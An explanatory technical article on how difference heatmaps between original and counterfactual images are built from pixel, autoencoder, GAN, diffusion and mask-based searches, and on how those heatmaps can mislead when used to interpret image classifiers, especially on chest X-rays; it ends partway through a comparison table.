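# Difference heatmaps between original and counterfactual images: how they are made, what they show about a model, and how they mislead

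## What a difference heatmap is and what it is meant to show

A difference heatmap shows where an image and an edited copy of it differ. Researchers use these heatmaps to study image classifiers and other vision models, whose workings are hard to understand from their weights. They edit an input image until the model under study, called the *explained model*, gives a different output. The edited copy is called the *counterfactual image*. They then subtract one image from the other and colour each pixel by the size of the change. They hope the coloured areas mark the evidence behind the explained model's output.

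Difference heatmaps are often tested on chest X-rays. Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the black-box smoothly*, trained a classifier on about 198,000 frontal chest X-rays to score 14 findings, among them pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid between the lung and the chest wall. In one example, the classifier gives an X-ray a positive result for effusion. A second network redraws the X-ray so that the result turns negative, and the meniscus, the curved upper edge of the fluid, disappears. The difference map is bright mostly low in the lung, where a radiologist would look. The classifier may well detect effusions by the edge of the fluid, but the subtraction alone does not establish this.

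### Scores, gradients and saliency maps

A classifier's output score is the number behind its verdict. For an image $x$ the network computes a raw score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$. Where the classes exclude one another, the softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}.$$

The probability of "cat" can rise merely because the score for "dog" fell. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses raw scores for this reason. A patient can have several findings at once, so a chest classifier gives each finding its own probability between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns it into a yes or a no. Below, $f(x)$ stands for whichever of these outputs is being explained.

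The gradient of the score is a list of slopes, one per pixel, each giving how fast the score would rise if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all the slopes in a single backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues explain why the slopes can be read as importance by starting from a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w^T x + b$, in which the size of the weight $w_i$ is a fair measure of how much pixel $i$ matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $x_0$, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the gradient at $x_0$. An X-ray with an effusion and the same X-ray without one are usually too far apart for this approximation to hold.

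A saliency map is a heatmap that scores how important each pixel is to an output the model has already given. The oldest kind for deep networks shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value among the channels. These maps tend to look speckled.

Grad-CAM works further inside the network. A convolutional layer holds a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative values to zero:

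$$L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

Stretching $L$ to the size of the image produces a smooth blob instead of speckle, but the resolution is no finer than the layer's.

Integrated gradients replace the slope at one point with the slopes along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline image $b$ to the input $x$, and pixel $i$ receives

$$(x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + t(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

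These values add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, so the map divides the whole difference in output among the pixels. The baseline is usually an all-zero image, as in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (Cohen, Brooks and colleagues, 2021). A pixel that equals the baseline gets exactly zero, however much the model depends on it. With this baseline, those pixels are black in many datasets but mid-grey in the paper's, where values run from −1024 to 1024. Cohen and colleagues also warn that a saliency map may show little more than edges.

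### The counterfactual image as a minimisation

The counterfactual image is the solution, or in practice an approximate solution, of a constrained minimisation:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'.$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y'$ is the output the investigator has chosen, and $d$ measures the distance between images. The plain difference heatmap shows $|x' - x|$ at each pixel.

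The general idea comes from a law-and-technology paper. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted something a person could use after an automated refusal: the bank denied the loan at an income of £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. An explanation of this form requires no account of the model's internals. It borrows from philosophy the notion of a closest possible world, the smallest departure from the facts under which the outcome differs. To compute it they fold the constraint into a penalty,

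$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

A small $\lambda$ keeps $x'$ near the original. The solver repeatedly raises $\lambda$ and solves again, increasing the penalty for missing the target output. Only the input changes; the model's weights stay fixed.

The choice of distance $d$ strongly affects which counterfactual the search finds, and therefore some of what a difference heatmap shows. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then searched for the changes that would bring a student's prediction to the overall average. For one student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, the search with plain squared distance lowered the grade average to 1.5 and the exam score only to 38.4. When they rescaled each variable by its spread in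 the data, the search on the same model and student lowered the grade average only to 3.0 and the exam score to 34. In an image, squared distance favours faint changes spread over many pixels, while a sum of absolute changes favours altering a few.

Deep image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, in which a change too small for a person to notice flips the output. The smallest such change is, in Wachter and colleagues' words, "a counterfactual by a different name". It solves the minimisation, but a radiologist would learn nothing from its difference heatmap. Wachter and colleagues took this failure to mean that the edited image was no longer in the space of real images, and thought that counterfactuals for images would not be reliable without more research into how to characterise that space. A milder version of the problem had appeared in their tabular data, where race could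 only be 0 or 1 but the unconstrained search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4.

Counterfactual images are usually expected to meet three requirements, which Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) list in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* as validity (the output does change), proximity (the image changes little) and plausibility (the result still looks like a real image of its kind). These requirements conflict with each other. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026), a paper on medical images, criticizes methods that seek the smallest change because their counterfactuals pick out discriminating features but don't look like anything a clinician would see.

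The generator is meant to keep the counterfactual plausible. It is an image model that has learned from many examples what images of some kind look like and can produce new ones. In a common design, an encoder compresses the X-ray into a short list of numbers and a decoder turns such a list back into an X-ray. The search for a counterfactual changes the numbers instead of the pixels, so the result should look roughly like an X-ray. Autoencoders, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models can all be used as generators. Counterfactual methods began to be used on images around 2018, when Joshi and co-workers changed an image's numbers step by step until the classifier's predicted class changed, as described by Cohen and colleagues. According to Singla and colleagues, much of the early generative work was limited to simple datasets of handwritten digits and celebrity faces.

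Using a generator to make the counterfactual means explaining one opaque network with another. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that it is hard to tell whether the resulting image reflects the classifier's decision boundary or the generator's own tendencies. Their method shifts pixel values in a small patch towards values that were already sufficient evidence for the classifier in a similar positive image. To do without a generator, they drop the requirement that the result be clinically realistic, which they argue is unnecessary for auditing a model.

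### Two different questions

A saliency map is meant to show which pixels a model's output depends on, while a counterfactual image is meant to show what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Someone can know a lot about which pixels matter without knowing what change would produce a different output.

When a classifier reports an enlarged heart and the saliency map highlights the heart, the classifier may be responding to the heart's size, its density, or a pacemaker lying on top of it. Singla and colleagues point out that saliency maps for different diseases may also look alike when the diseases affect the same region. A counterfactual in which the heart has shrunk narrows down the possibilities considerably. *Explaining in Style* (2021), which describes a GAN-based method called StylEx, argues that heatmaps can show where a change would matter but not how to make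 it, and that they work badly for properties such as size and colour, which have no single location. It gives the example of a network that separates cats from dogs, where a better explanation would be that larger pupils would lower the probability of "cat" by ten percent. *GANterfactual* makes the same point about texture, where a patient or doctor who knows which area was important must still guess what about it was important.

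Counterfactuals also show what evidence the original image lacks. If a classifier finds no tumour in a brain scan, there may be nothing in the scan to highlight. Kelly and colleagues note that explanations that mask parts of the image are poorly suited to such negative results, because they were built to locate a tumour. Editing the scan until the classifier reports a tumour shows how much change, and where, would have been enough to produce that result.

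The contrast between gradients and counterfactual images is less clean than it sounds, because a gradient is already a small counterfactual. Simonyan and colleagues interpret a large slope as marking a pixel that needs the least change to affect the score the most. The sign of the slope also gives the direction of that change, until taking the absolute value discards it. But a gradient describes an infinitesimal change to the image, whereas a counterfactual image makes a finite one.

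The other complication is that the difference heatmap, $|x' - x|$, discards the sign of each change. Added fluid and removed fluid appear in the same colour, and a shrunken heart appears as a bright rim. Most of what the counterfactual adds about direction is in the pair of images, so a reader who sees only the heatmap learns little more than where the images differ.

### Three readings of a bright region

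A bright patch on a difference heatmap invites three statements:

- The generator changed these pixels.
- The explained model responded to the change.
- The patch is where the two classes differ in the world.

Only the statement about the model's response is a claim about the model. People easily mistake one statement for another, partly because all three seem true in a good case such as the effusion X-ray.

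Subtracting one image from the other shows which pixels the generator changed, but some of those changes may not be needed to produce the chosen output. Many edits could produce that output, and Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues (2022), in *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis*, warn that a search with so few constraints can introduce irrelevant changes, especially when the classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated. Some changes occur even when no edit is requested. Cohen and colleagues passed X-rays through their autoencoder without editing them, which produces a copy called the *reconstruction*. Copying alone lowered the classifiers' scores by an average of 0.12 for X-rays that had the finding in question and 0.04 for those that did not, so the autoencoder had evidently lost something the classifiers used.

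For the model's response, a flipped output proves only that all the changes together were enough. It does not divide the credit among them. With a linear classifier the accounting is explicit:

$$f(x') - f(x) = \sum_i w_i\,(x'_i - x_i).$$

In a linear model, each pixel contributes its change times its weight to the change in the output, but the heatmap shows only the pixel's change. Suppose the generator alters the shoulder by 40 grey levels, where every weight is zero, and the base of the lung by 5, where the weights are large. The heatmap is eight times brighter at the shoulder, even though the change in the output comes entirely from the lung. In a deep network, the weights vary from image to image and the contributions interact, so the contributions are harder to calculate, but a pixel's change still differs from its contribution.

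Some researchers use difference heatmaps to map how the classes themselves differ, which is a legitimate aim. *Generating healthy counterfactuals with denoising diffusion bridge models* (2025) describes turning brain scans of stroke patients into healthy-looking versions and comparing the two to find the lesion. But a classifier may rely on something else entirely. Singla and colleagues compared their generator, trained to satisfy the classifier, with a CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate between normal and abnormal X-rays without consulting the classifier. The CycleGAN's images scored as more realistic, yet for effusion they flipped the classifier's output in only 49% of cases, against 97% for the generator trained with the classifier. A flip counted only if the output moved by more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the failures may still have shifted it noticeably. Even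 so, a heatmap from one of those failures would mark what makes an X-ray look diseased, even though those changes did not flip the classifier's output.

Sometimes the purpose of an audit is to find this mismatch. Kelly and colleagues show a brain scan in which a human annotator outlined a tumour but the classifier detected none. The smallest edit that makes the classifier report a tumour shows what change is enough to alter its output, but not where the real tumour is. If a medically meaningless smudge is enough, the auditor learns that the classifier can report a tumour for the wrong reason. Wachter and colleagues make the same distinction for counterfactuals in general, which describe what a model "believes", whether or not it is true.

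Dark regions can also mislead. In the law-school example, with race restricted to its two permitted values, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race and those for white students did not. A reader who saw only a white student's counterfactual might have concluded that the network did not use race. Wachter and colleagues state that a counterfactual that leaves an attribute unchanged is no evidence that the attribute was irrelevant. Similarly, part of an X-ray may stay dark on the heatmap simply because the search did not need to change it.

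## Making the counterfactual image

A difference heatmap depends on both the model being explained and the search that produced the counterfactual image. Researchers have searched over raw pixels, the compressed codes of autoencoders, and the outputs of GANs and diffusion models. Each kind of search can reach only some images, and these limits affect which areas of the heatmap are bright or dark.

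### Changing the pixels directly

The simplest search lets every pixel vary freely and applies gradient descent to the penalised objective of Wachter and colleagues, with any loss $L_{\text{pred}}(f(x'), y')$ in place of the squared error. It needs only the model being explained, not a generator or training images. But on a deep network, it tends to produce an adversarial example.

A one-step version, the fast gradient sign method, shows why. It moves every pixel by the same small amount $\eta$, up or down, whichever lowers the loss:

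$$x' = x - \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_{\text{pred}}(f(x), y')\big).$$

(Oueslati and colleagues print a plus sign here, which would push the output away from $y'$.) Suppose the loss is simply minus the raw score of the target class. To first order, the step then raises that score by

$$\eta \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial S_{y'}}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

No term in the sum is negative, so the total grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\eta$. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. If the average slope were 0.001 per grey level, changing every pixel by one grey level, which nobody would see, would raise the score by about 50, far more than is normally needed to flip the model's prediction.

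The heatmap is nearly useless when the counterfactual is made by a single step along the sign of the gradient. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly $\eta$, so $|x'-x|$ is the same almost everywhere and the heatmap is almost all one colour. If the step follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, $x'-x$ is proportional to the gradient, and the heatmap is just the speckled gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues.

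One remedy is to train the classifier on adversarial examples until small perturbations no longer change its prediction. Pixel searches on the resulting *robust* classifier give more meaningful edits, but Oueslati and colleagues note that robust classifiers are often considerably less accurate. Retraining also doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a classifier already in use. Most later work leaves the classifier unchanged and restricts the images that the search can reach.

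### Moving through an autoencoder's latent space

Cohen and colleagues restrict the search to images that an autoencoder can draw. Write $E$ for its encoder, $D$ for its decoder and $z = E(x)$ for the compressed X-ray, called its *latent* representation. Their method, latent shift, computes the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to $z$ and slides along it:

$$z_\lambda = z + \lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}, \qquad x'_\lambda = D(z_\lambda).$$

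Positive values of $\lambda$ exaggerate the finding and negative values remove it.

This is still gradient ascent on the classifier's score, so it is worth asking why it doesn't produce adversarial noise. Let $g$ be the gradient with respect to the pixels and $J$ the matrix of the decoder's own slopes, one row per pixel and one column per latent number. By the chain rule, the gradient in latent space is $J^T g$, and for small $\lambda$

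$$x'_\lambda \approx D(z) + \lambda\, J J^T g.$$

The edit is the pixel gradient multiplied by $JJ^T$, which removes any pattern that small changes to the latent vector cannot produce. An autoencoder trained to reproduce X-rays through a narrow bottleneck has little capacity to encode speckle, so most of the speckle disappears and broad anatomical changes remain.

The width of the bottleneck sets the strength of this filter. Cohen and colleagues settled on 4,608 numbers, about one for every eleven pixels of their 224-by-224 images, after comparing several widths on an X-ray with an enlarged heart while keeping the classifier fixed. Wide bottlenecks produced spotty changes around the heart that did not clearly make it larger or smaller. Narrower ones let the heart shrink and grow, but the narrowest lost small features such as the ribs. The heatmap therefore changed with a setting unrelated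 to the classifier. Overlap with expert annotations did not offer a way to choose the width, because wide bottlenecks scored higher on overlap even though their explanations looked worse.

Cohen and colleagues set the size of the shift by searching for the range of $\lambda$ over which the score falls by 30% and rises by 5%. They allow a larger fall because they found that the pathology is clearest when the sequence of images removes it. This rule does not require the classification to change. A confident positive can remain positive after losing 30% of its score, so some of these images show only what lowers the score and are not counterfactuals in the strict sense.

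The method is easy to apply because the autoencoder and the classifier are trained separately, and any differentiable classifier will work. Cohen and colleagues used one autoencoder with three chest classifiers, so the classifiers' heatmaps can be compared fairly because they all depend on the same decoder. The decoder also limits what the heatmap can show. If it cannot reproduce a small text marker, the marker will not appear on the heatmap, even if the classifier depends on it.

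### A GAN conditioned on the classifier's output

A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Singla and colleagues used this set-up to train a single generator that edits any chest X-ray in one pass. The user supplies the image and a desired change $\delta$ in the classifier's output, and the generator returns

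$$x_\delta = G\big(E(x),\, c_f(x,\delta)\big), \qquad f(x_\delta) \approx f(x) + \delta.$$

Here $c_f$ is the number of the bin that contains the desired output. Singla and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins, ten for a bin width of 0.1, so the user can change the X-ray step by step from normal to abnormal.

Besides fooling the discriminator, the generator has to satisfy the classifier. A Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between probabilities that is zero when they agree, penalises the gap between the output the classifier gives and the output the user asked for:

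$$D_{KL}\big(f(x_\delta)\,\|\,f(x)+\delta\big).$$

Training the generator requires gradients through the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. The classifier's outputs alone are therefore not enough, and "black-box" in the paper's title means only that the method ignores the classifier's internals.

Other loss terms help the edited image still show the same patient. Asking for no change should return the original X-ray, as should editing it by $\delta$ and then by $-\delta$. GANs with an encoder tend to drop small or unusual details, so Singla and colleagues compare these reconstructions with the original using two more networks, one that outlines the anatomy and one that detects foreign objects such as pacemakers.

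Keeping pacemakers in place removes accidental bright spots from the heatmap, but it can also hide a shortcut. If a classifier has learned to associate pacemakers with disease, the most direct counterfactual would erase the pacemaker. The training loss discourages this indirectly. It compares the reconstructions, not $x_\delta$ itself, but $x_\delta$ has to carry enough information for the reconstruction to restore the pacemaker. A pacemaker that stays dark on one of these heatmaps is therefore only weak evidence that the classifier ignores it.

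The published evaluation rewards the same behaviour. The survey *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (2022) lists the three measures that Singla and colleagues used: visual quality, how often the classifier's prediction flips, and how well foreign objects are preserved. They measured visual quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID, lower is better), which compares the statistics of features that a recognition network extracts from two sets of images.

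Cohen and colleagues object to this approach on practical grounds. GANs train slowly and unreliably, and the generator has to be trained with the classifier's signal, so it can't simply be attached to another existing classifier.

### Translating one class into the other

VA-GAN, which Baumgartner and colleagues published in 2018, does without a classifier altogether. It trains a network $M$ on two sets of images, say diseased and healthy. The network's output is a map that turns a diseased image into a healthy-looking one when added to it, $x' = x + M(x)$. In outline, the objective is

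$$\min_M \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{healthy}}\big[D(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{diseased}}\big[D(x+M(x))\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{diseased}}\,\|M(x)\|_1 .$$

The discriminator $D$ learns to give real healthy images high scores and edited images low scores, while $M$ learns to raise the scores $D$ gives its edited images. The final term sums the absolute changes, which keeps the map sparse.

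$M(x)$ is already the signed difference, so no subtraction is needed. But the objective does not include $f$, so two classifiers that behave in opposite ways would get the same map. VA-GAN's map can help locate disease, but it is not evidence of what a classifier relies on. The more recent *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* also generates a counterfactual with a GAN and measures its difference from the original, using synthetic images, tuberculosis images and brain-tumour scans.

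CycleGAN trains one generator, $G$, to turn normal images into abnormal ones and another, $F$, to do the reverse. Each has its own discriminator. A cycle loss, $\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1$, penalizes differences between the original image and the one recovered by applying $G$ and then $F$, which discourages $G from producing an image of a different patient. This training doesn't use the classifier either, which is why CycleGAN has a low flip rate for effusion.

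GANterfactual fixes this by adding a term to the CycleGAN loss that penalises a translated image when the classifier does not assign it to the target class. The result then depends on the explained model, but the other loss terms still push the image towards a typical member of the target class. For example, if abnormal X-rays in the training set are mostly darker, the generator may darken the image whether or not the classifier uses brightness. The resulting heatmap mixes evidence that the classifier uses with differences between the two sets of images that it does not use, in unknown proportions.

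### Diffusion steered by the classifier

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, noise is added to a clean image $x$ in steps, so that after $t$ steps it has become

$$\tilde z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near one to near zero. A network learns to undo the steps. To edit an existing image, researchers add noise only part of the way, enough to blur the details but not the layout, and let the network redraw the image while the classifier steers each step.

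DiME, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie introduced in 2022, was the first counterfactual method to work this way. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, reuse much of its machinery and set it out in detail. At each step the network predicts a mean $\mu(z_t)$ and a variance $\Sigma(z_t)$ for the slightly cleaner image, and the gradient of a loss shifts the mean:

$$z_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(z_t) - \Sigma(z_t)\nabla L,\; \Sigma(z_t)\big),$$

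$$L = \lambda_c L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_p L_{\text{perc}} + \lambda_1 \|x_t - x\|_1 .$$

The first term of the loss moves the image towards the target class, the second keeps it perceptually similar to the original, and the third penalises pixel changes directly. DiME tries classification weights $\lambda_c$ of 8, 10 and 15 until the classifier's prediction flips.

The classifier being explained was trained only on clean images, so its gradient on a noisy one is unreliable. DiME therefore fully denoises the current image before every step to give the classifier a clean version, $x_t$. Its standard schedule starts from noise level 60, so the number of denoising steps is about $60 + 59 + \dots + 1 = 1830$, consistent with the figure of around 1,800 given by Oueslati and colleagues. FastDiME replaces this full denoising with a one-step estimate of the clean image, which is much faster but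 gives the classifier a poorer image.

DiME redraws the entire picture. The noise blurs the hair and background as thoroughly as the mouth, and the network fills them in again using the general patterns of faces it learned in training. The result also varies from run to run. Guo and colleagues generated counterfactuals for the same faces five times with different random noise, and the average perceptual distance between the results was 0.214 for DiME and 0.040 for their own method, which confines the edit to part of the image. They attribute DiME's larger value to changes in irrelevant background regions. A single DiME heatmap therefore contains some features that would disappear on a second run.

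DVCE, also from 2022, makes its edits in one diffusion run using a second, robust classifier. It combines the gradients of the two classifiers through a cone projection, which limits the angle between the direction of the edit and a reference gradient. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) object that when the two gradients differ strongly, the edit follows mainly the robust classifier. The heatmap would then reflect the robust classifier instead of the one under audit. They were promoting a competing method, but their objection applies to any procedure that uses a second classifier to clean up the gradients of the first.

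Latent diffusion counterfactual explanations (LDCE), introduced in 2023, apply the classifier's guidance inside the compressed latent space of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Each cell of that space covers 8 by 8 pixels, so even a small edit spreads over a patch. Decoding also slightly changes the rest of the picture. Luu and colleagues, who use the same image model, had to fine-tune its decoder to keep the background from changing.

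These methods work much better on faces than on varied photographs. DiME flipped 97.2% of smile classifications in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and 90.5% of driving decisions on street scenes. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, it flipped none between zebra and sorrel horse in either direction, while LDCE flipped 88%. Published figures for a single method can also differ by more than the gaps between competing methods. For DVCE, Guo and colleagues quote a flip rate of 57.8% and an FID of 33.1, while Luu and colleagues, who ran it on a different classifier, report 83.0% and 124.9.

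Oueslati and colleagues (2026) instead build the classifier into the diffusion model, with a layer of human-readable concepts that the user can switch on and off. This removes the problem of noisy images, but the method then explains only the built-in classifier, and an auditor would still need another method to examine a separate one.

### Infilling part of the image

A different way to keep the edit local is to delete a region and let a generator paint over it. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, describe each candidate edit by a mask $z$ with one entry per pixel, 1 for pixels to keep and 0 for pixels to replace:

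$$\phi(x,z) = z \odot x + (1-z)\odot \hat x .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\hat x$ is the generator's prediction of the missing pixels from the remaining ones. Earlier methods replaced the missing pixels with a blur, random colours or flat grey, which produced images unlike any in the classifier's training data.

Chang and colleagues compare two searches over masks. Writing $s$ for the classifier's confidence in the original class, as log-odds, one search looks for the smallest region whose replacement lowers the confidence, and the other for the smallest region that keeps the confidence high on its own:

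$$\min_z \; s\big(\phi(x,z)\big) + \lambda\|1-z\|_1, \qquad \min_z \; -s\big(\phi(x,z)\big) + \lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

(The paper has the two size penalties swapped, which doesn't fit its own definition of $z$.) There are too many possible masks to try them all, so the search gives each pixel its own probability of replacement and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent, which takes about a minute per image. The final probabilities form the saliency map.

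The search for the smallest deletion is closer to making a counterfactual image than the second search, but it proved less trustworthy. Its maps contained more scattered artifacts, especially with a flat-colour fill. Chang and colleagues suspect the same weakness that makes adversarial examples possible. Confidence in one class falls if confidence in any of the other 999 rises, which can happen in many ways. The search never optimises the painted pixels directly, but it can still take advantage of this weakness by changing the shape of the mask. Chang and colleagues used the second search for the rest of their experiments.

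On 1,971 ImageNet images, Chang and colleagues measured how much of each map fell outside the box around the labelled object. Maps made with a good generator, a GAN trained for infilling, had the smallest share outside the box. But the measure counts everything outside the box as an error, so an accurate map would score worse if the classifier recognised ducks partly by the water.

Subtracting the infilled image from the original gives a difference heatmap whose brightness depends on how much the infill differs in color from what it replaced. Painting out a white goose leaves a bright patch against dark water but a faint one against snow, even if the classifier's confidence falls by the same amount. The mask is usually a better guide to which parts of the image mattered to the classifier.

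### Confining the edit with a mask

Recent diffusion methods combine steering with masks, and they differ mainly in how they choose the mask. ACE (2023) chooses it with a difference heatmap. It first makes a rough counterfactual of the whole image, then finds the pixels that changed most, keeps the changes there and restores the rest.

Sobieski and colleagues, at the ICLR conference in 2025, put the constraint into the problem itself. Their region-constrained counterfactuals may change only the pixels in a region $R$:

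$$(1-R)\odot(x'-x) = 0.$$

One method chooses the region with integrated gradients and fills it with a diffusion-type model that learns to convert one image into another. In the figures Guo and colleagues collected, this method changed the classifier's prediction for 94.7% of the zebra and sorrel images with an FID of 8.0, by far the most realistic result on that pair. Fixing the region also helps an auditor, who can conclude from a changed prediction that changing this region alone was enough.

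Luu and colleagues choose the region with Score-CAM, which is related to Grad-CAM but weights each activation map by its measured effect on the output instead of its gradient. They select the area where the map for the original class exceeds a hand-set threshold, use latent diffusion to redraw it towards the new class, and set the classifier's gradient to zero everywhere else. In a test on 100 images, a threshold of 0.5 gave a flip rate of 100%. Raising it to 0.7 reduced the area to edit, and the flip rate fell to 95%. Even with the decoder fine-tuned, the background outside this area differed from the original by a mean squared error of 0.0081, so the dark part of these heatmaps is not quite zero.

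MaskDiME, the method of Guo and colleagues from February 2026, recomputes its mask at every step. It takes the gradient of the classification loss on the current clean estimate and selects the pixels with the largest values, the top 5% for smiles and the top 10% for most other tasks, then widens the selection slightly. The steered update applies inside this mask $M^z_t$, and outside it the method puts back the original image with the appropriate amount of noise:

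$$z_{t-1} = M^z_t \odot \mathcal{N}\big(\mu - \Sigma\nabla L,\; \Sigma\big) + (1-M^z_t)\odot \tilde z_{t-1}.$$

A smaller mask inside the first controls which changes reach the clean estimate that the classifier sees.

Guo and colleagues removed the parts of the method one at a time on the smile task. Without any mask, strong guidance flipped 100% of the classifier's predictions but gave an FID of 15.94 and visible artifacts. A fixed mask lowered the FID to 4.21, and the changing masks lowered it to 0.71. The flip rate measures only success against the classifier, so an adversarial example would score just as well.

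FiRe, which Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, published in August, stops moving through the noise levels. It mixes the original with noise once, in a proportion of 60 to 40, and then edits this one noisy image repeatedly:

$$Z^{k+1} = M_{\text{hard}}\odot\big(Z^k - \eta_k\nabla L\big) + (1-M_{\text{hard}})\odot Z^0 .$$

After each edit, a second network turns $Z^{k+1}$ into a clean image in a single step, and the classifier scores it. The loop ends when the target class reaches a probability of 0.85, or after 15 rounds. The hard mask comes from smoothed gradients and can only grow, so a half-finished edit doesn't get frozen. A separate soft-edged mask controls which changes are visible in the final image.

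Stopping early keeps the edit small. Without early stopping, the flip rate on higher-resolution faces stayed at 99.9%, but the FID rose from 1.98 to 3.47 and more unrelated facial attributes changed. The masks mattered more. A variant with no mask that followed the usual path through the noise levels produced a difference map with strong changes in the hair and background as well as the mouth. A reader of that map might have concluded that the classifier judged smiles partly by hair.

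The table below lists the published results on the CelebA smile task. The last column gives the average number of facial attributes that changed. An ideal edit would change only the smile and any attributes that naturally go with it.

| Method | Verdicts flipped | FID | Split FID | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME (2022) | 97.2% | 3.17 | 4.89 | 3.72 |
| ACE (2023), version penalising absolute change | 97.6% | 1.27 | 3.97 | 2.94 |
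| Region-constrained (2025) | 99.8% | 2.98 | 4.79 | 2.24 |
| MaskDiME (2026) | 100% | 0.71 | 3.29 | 2.78 |
| FiRe (2026) | 100% | 0.69 | 3.14 | 1.71 |

FID is biased toward methods that use masks, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, because an image mostly copied from the original will resemble the originals. Split FID reduces this bias by comparing the edited images with the half of the dataset they were not made from. MaskDiME improves on DiME by a factor of about 4.5 on FID and about 1.5 on split FID.

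For chest X-rays, Zeng and colleagues reran the competing methods at 512 by 512 pixels with the same classifier. The task was to remove a pacemaker that served as a shortcut for the classifier. FiRe and MaskDiME both flipped the classifier's prediction on every image, with FIDs of 17.4 and 22.0, compared with 51.7 for DiME. This comparison is fairer than the table for faces, which takes most of its numbers from earlier papers, but it covers only one kind of object, which has a sharp outline. Zeng and colleagues do not claim that the method works for medical images in general.

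Generation has also become faster. FiRe produced 1,000 small face images in 6.4 minutes, or about 0.4 seconds each, while Luu and colleagues needed about 150 seconds for each of their larger images. FiRe's time excludes training a new clean-image network for each dataset, which takes between 8.5 and 20.4 hours on four GPUs.

### The assumptions inside a mask

A mask makes a heatmap look more convincing because it removes the scattered changes that would otherwise make a reader suspicious. MaskDiME and FiRe copy the original pixels outside the mask, so those areas are dark in the heatmap whether or not the classifier uses them. If the classifier relies on something outside the mask, the search can't change it and has to flip the classification by changing what is inside. Even a flip rate of 100% therefore shows only that changes inside the mask were *sufficient*, and the classifier may normally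 use a different area.

Masks built from gradients inherit the weaknesses of gradients. Chang and colleagues mention saturation, where the evidence is so strong that a small change to it barely affects the output. The gradient is therefore close to zero where the classifier is most certain. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that gradients are noisy on datasets with many classes and can put the mask in the wrong place.

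The location of the edits also depends on which class is used to build the mask. Luu and colleagues use the evidence for the original class, so their edits replace features already in the image. This works for changing an Egyptian cat to a Persian, because the new fur goes where the old fur was. It would work badly for adding a tumour to a healthy brain scan, because the tumour might have to appear in tissue that contributed nothing to the original classification.

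FiRe has a less obvious restriction, which is that the final image can differ from the original in only one place. At each round it keeps only the largest connected patch of high-gradient pixels, and it makes the mask for the visible image from the current patch alone. If a classifier checks for fluid at the base of both lungs, the heatmap would show a single bright spot on one side, and the reader could not tell from the picture that the method cannot draw two. The size of the patch is also chosen in advance. Zeng and colleagues select the top 5% of pixels for smiles, 12% for age and 20% for pacemakers before taking the largest connected piece.

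Some masks hide what an auditor may be looking for. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) builds counterfactuals without a generator, by swapping in features from images of another class. It uses a segmentation model to exclude everything except the main object, to keep the explanations relevant and the search fast. But if a classifier identified a bird by the branch it sits on, the branch would not appear in the results.

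Masks also make some common checks circular. Guo and colleagues present the agreement between MaskDiME's edits and the classifier's saliency map as a strength, but MaskDiME uses a closely related map to choose where edits are allowed. Luu and colleagues use Score-CAM to choose the region to edit, then run Score-CAM on the finished counterfactuals to confirm that the edits matter. In both cases, agreement was likely whether or not the region was the right one. A better test would be to repeat the search with a different mask, or none, and see whether the heatmap still highlights the same area.

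The table below compares the methods. "Training data" means the images needed to train the generator and any supporting models, not counting those used to train the model being explained. If a pretrained generator exists, the user may not have to train anything.

| Method | Uses the explained model? | Needs its gradients? | Needs training data? | How local is the edit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pixel optimisation | Yes | Yes | No | Usually faint changes over the whole image |
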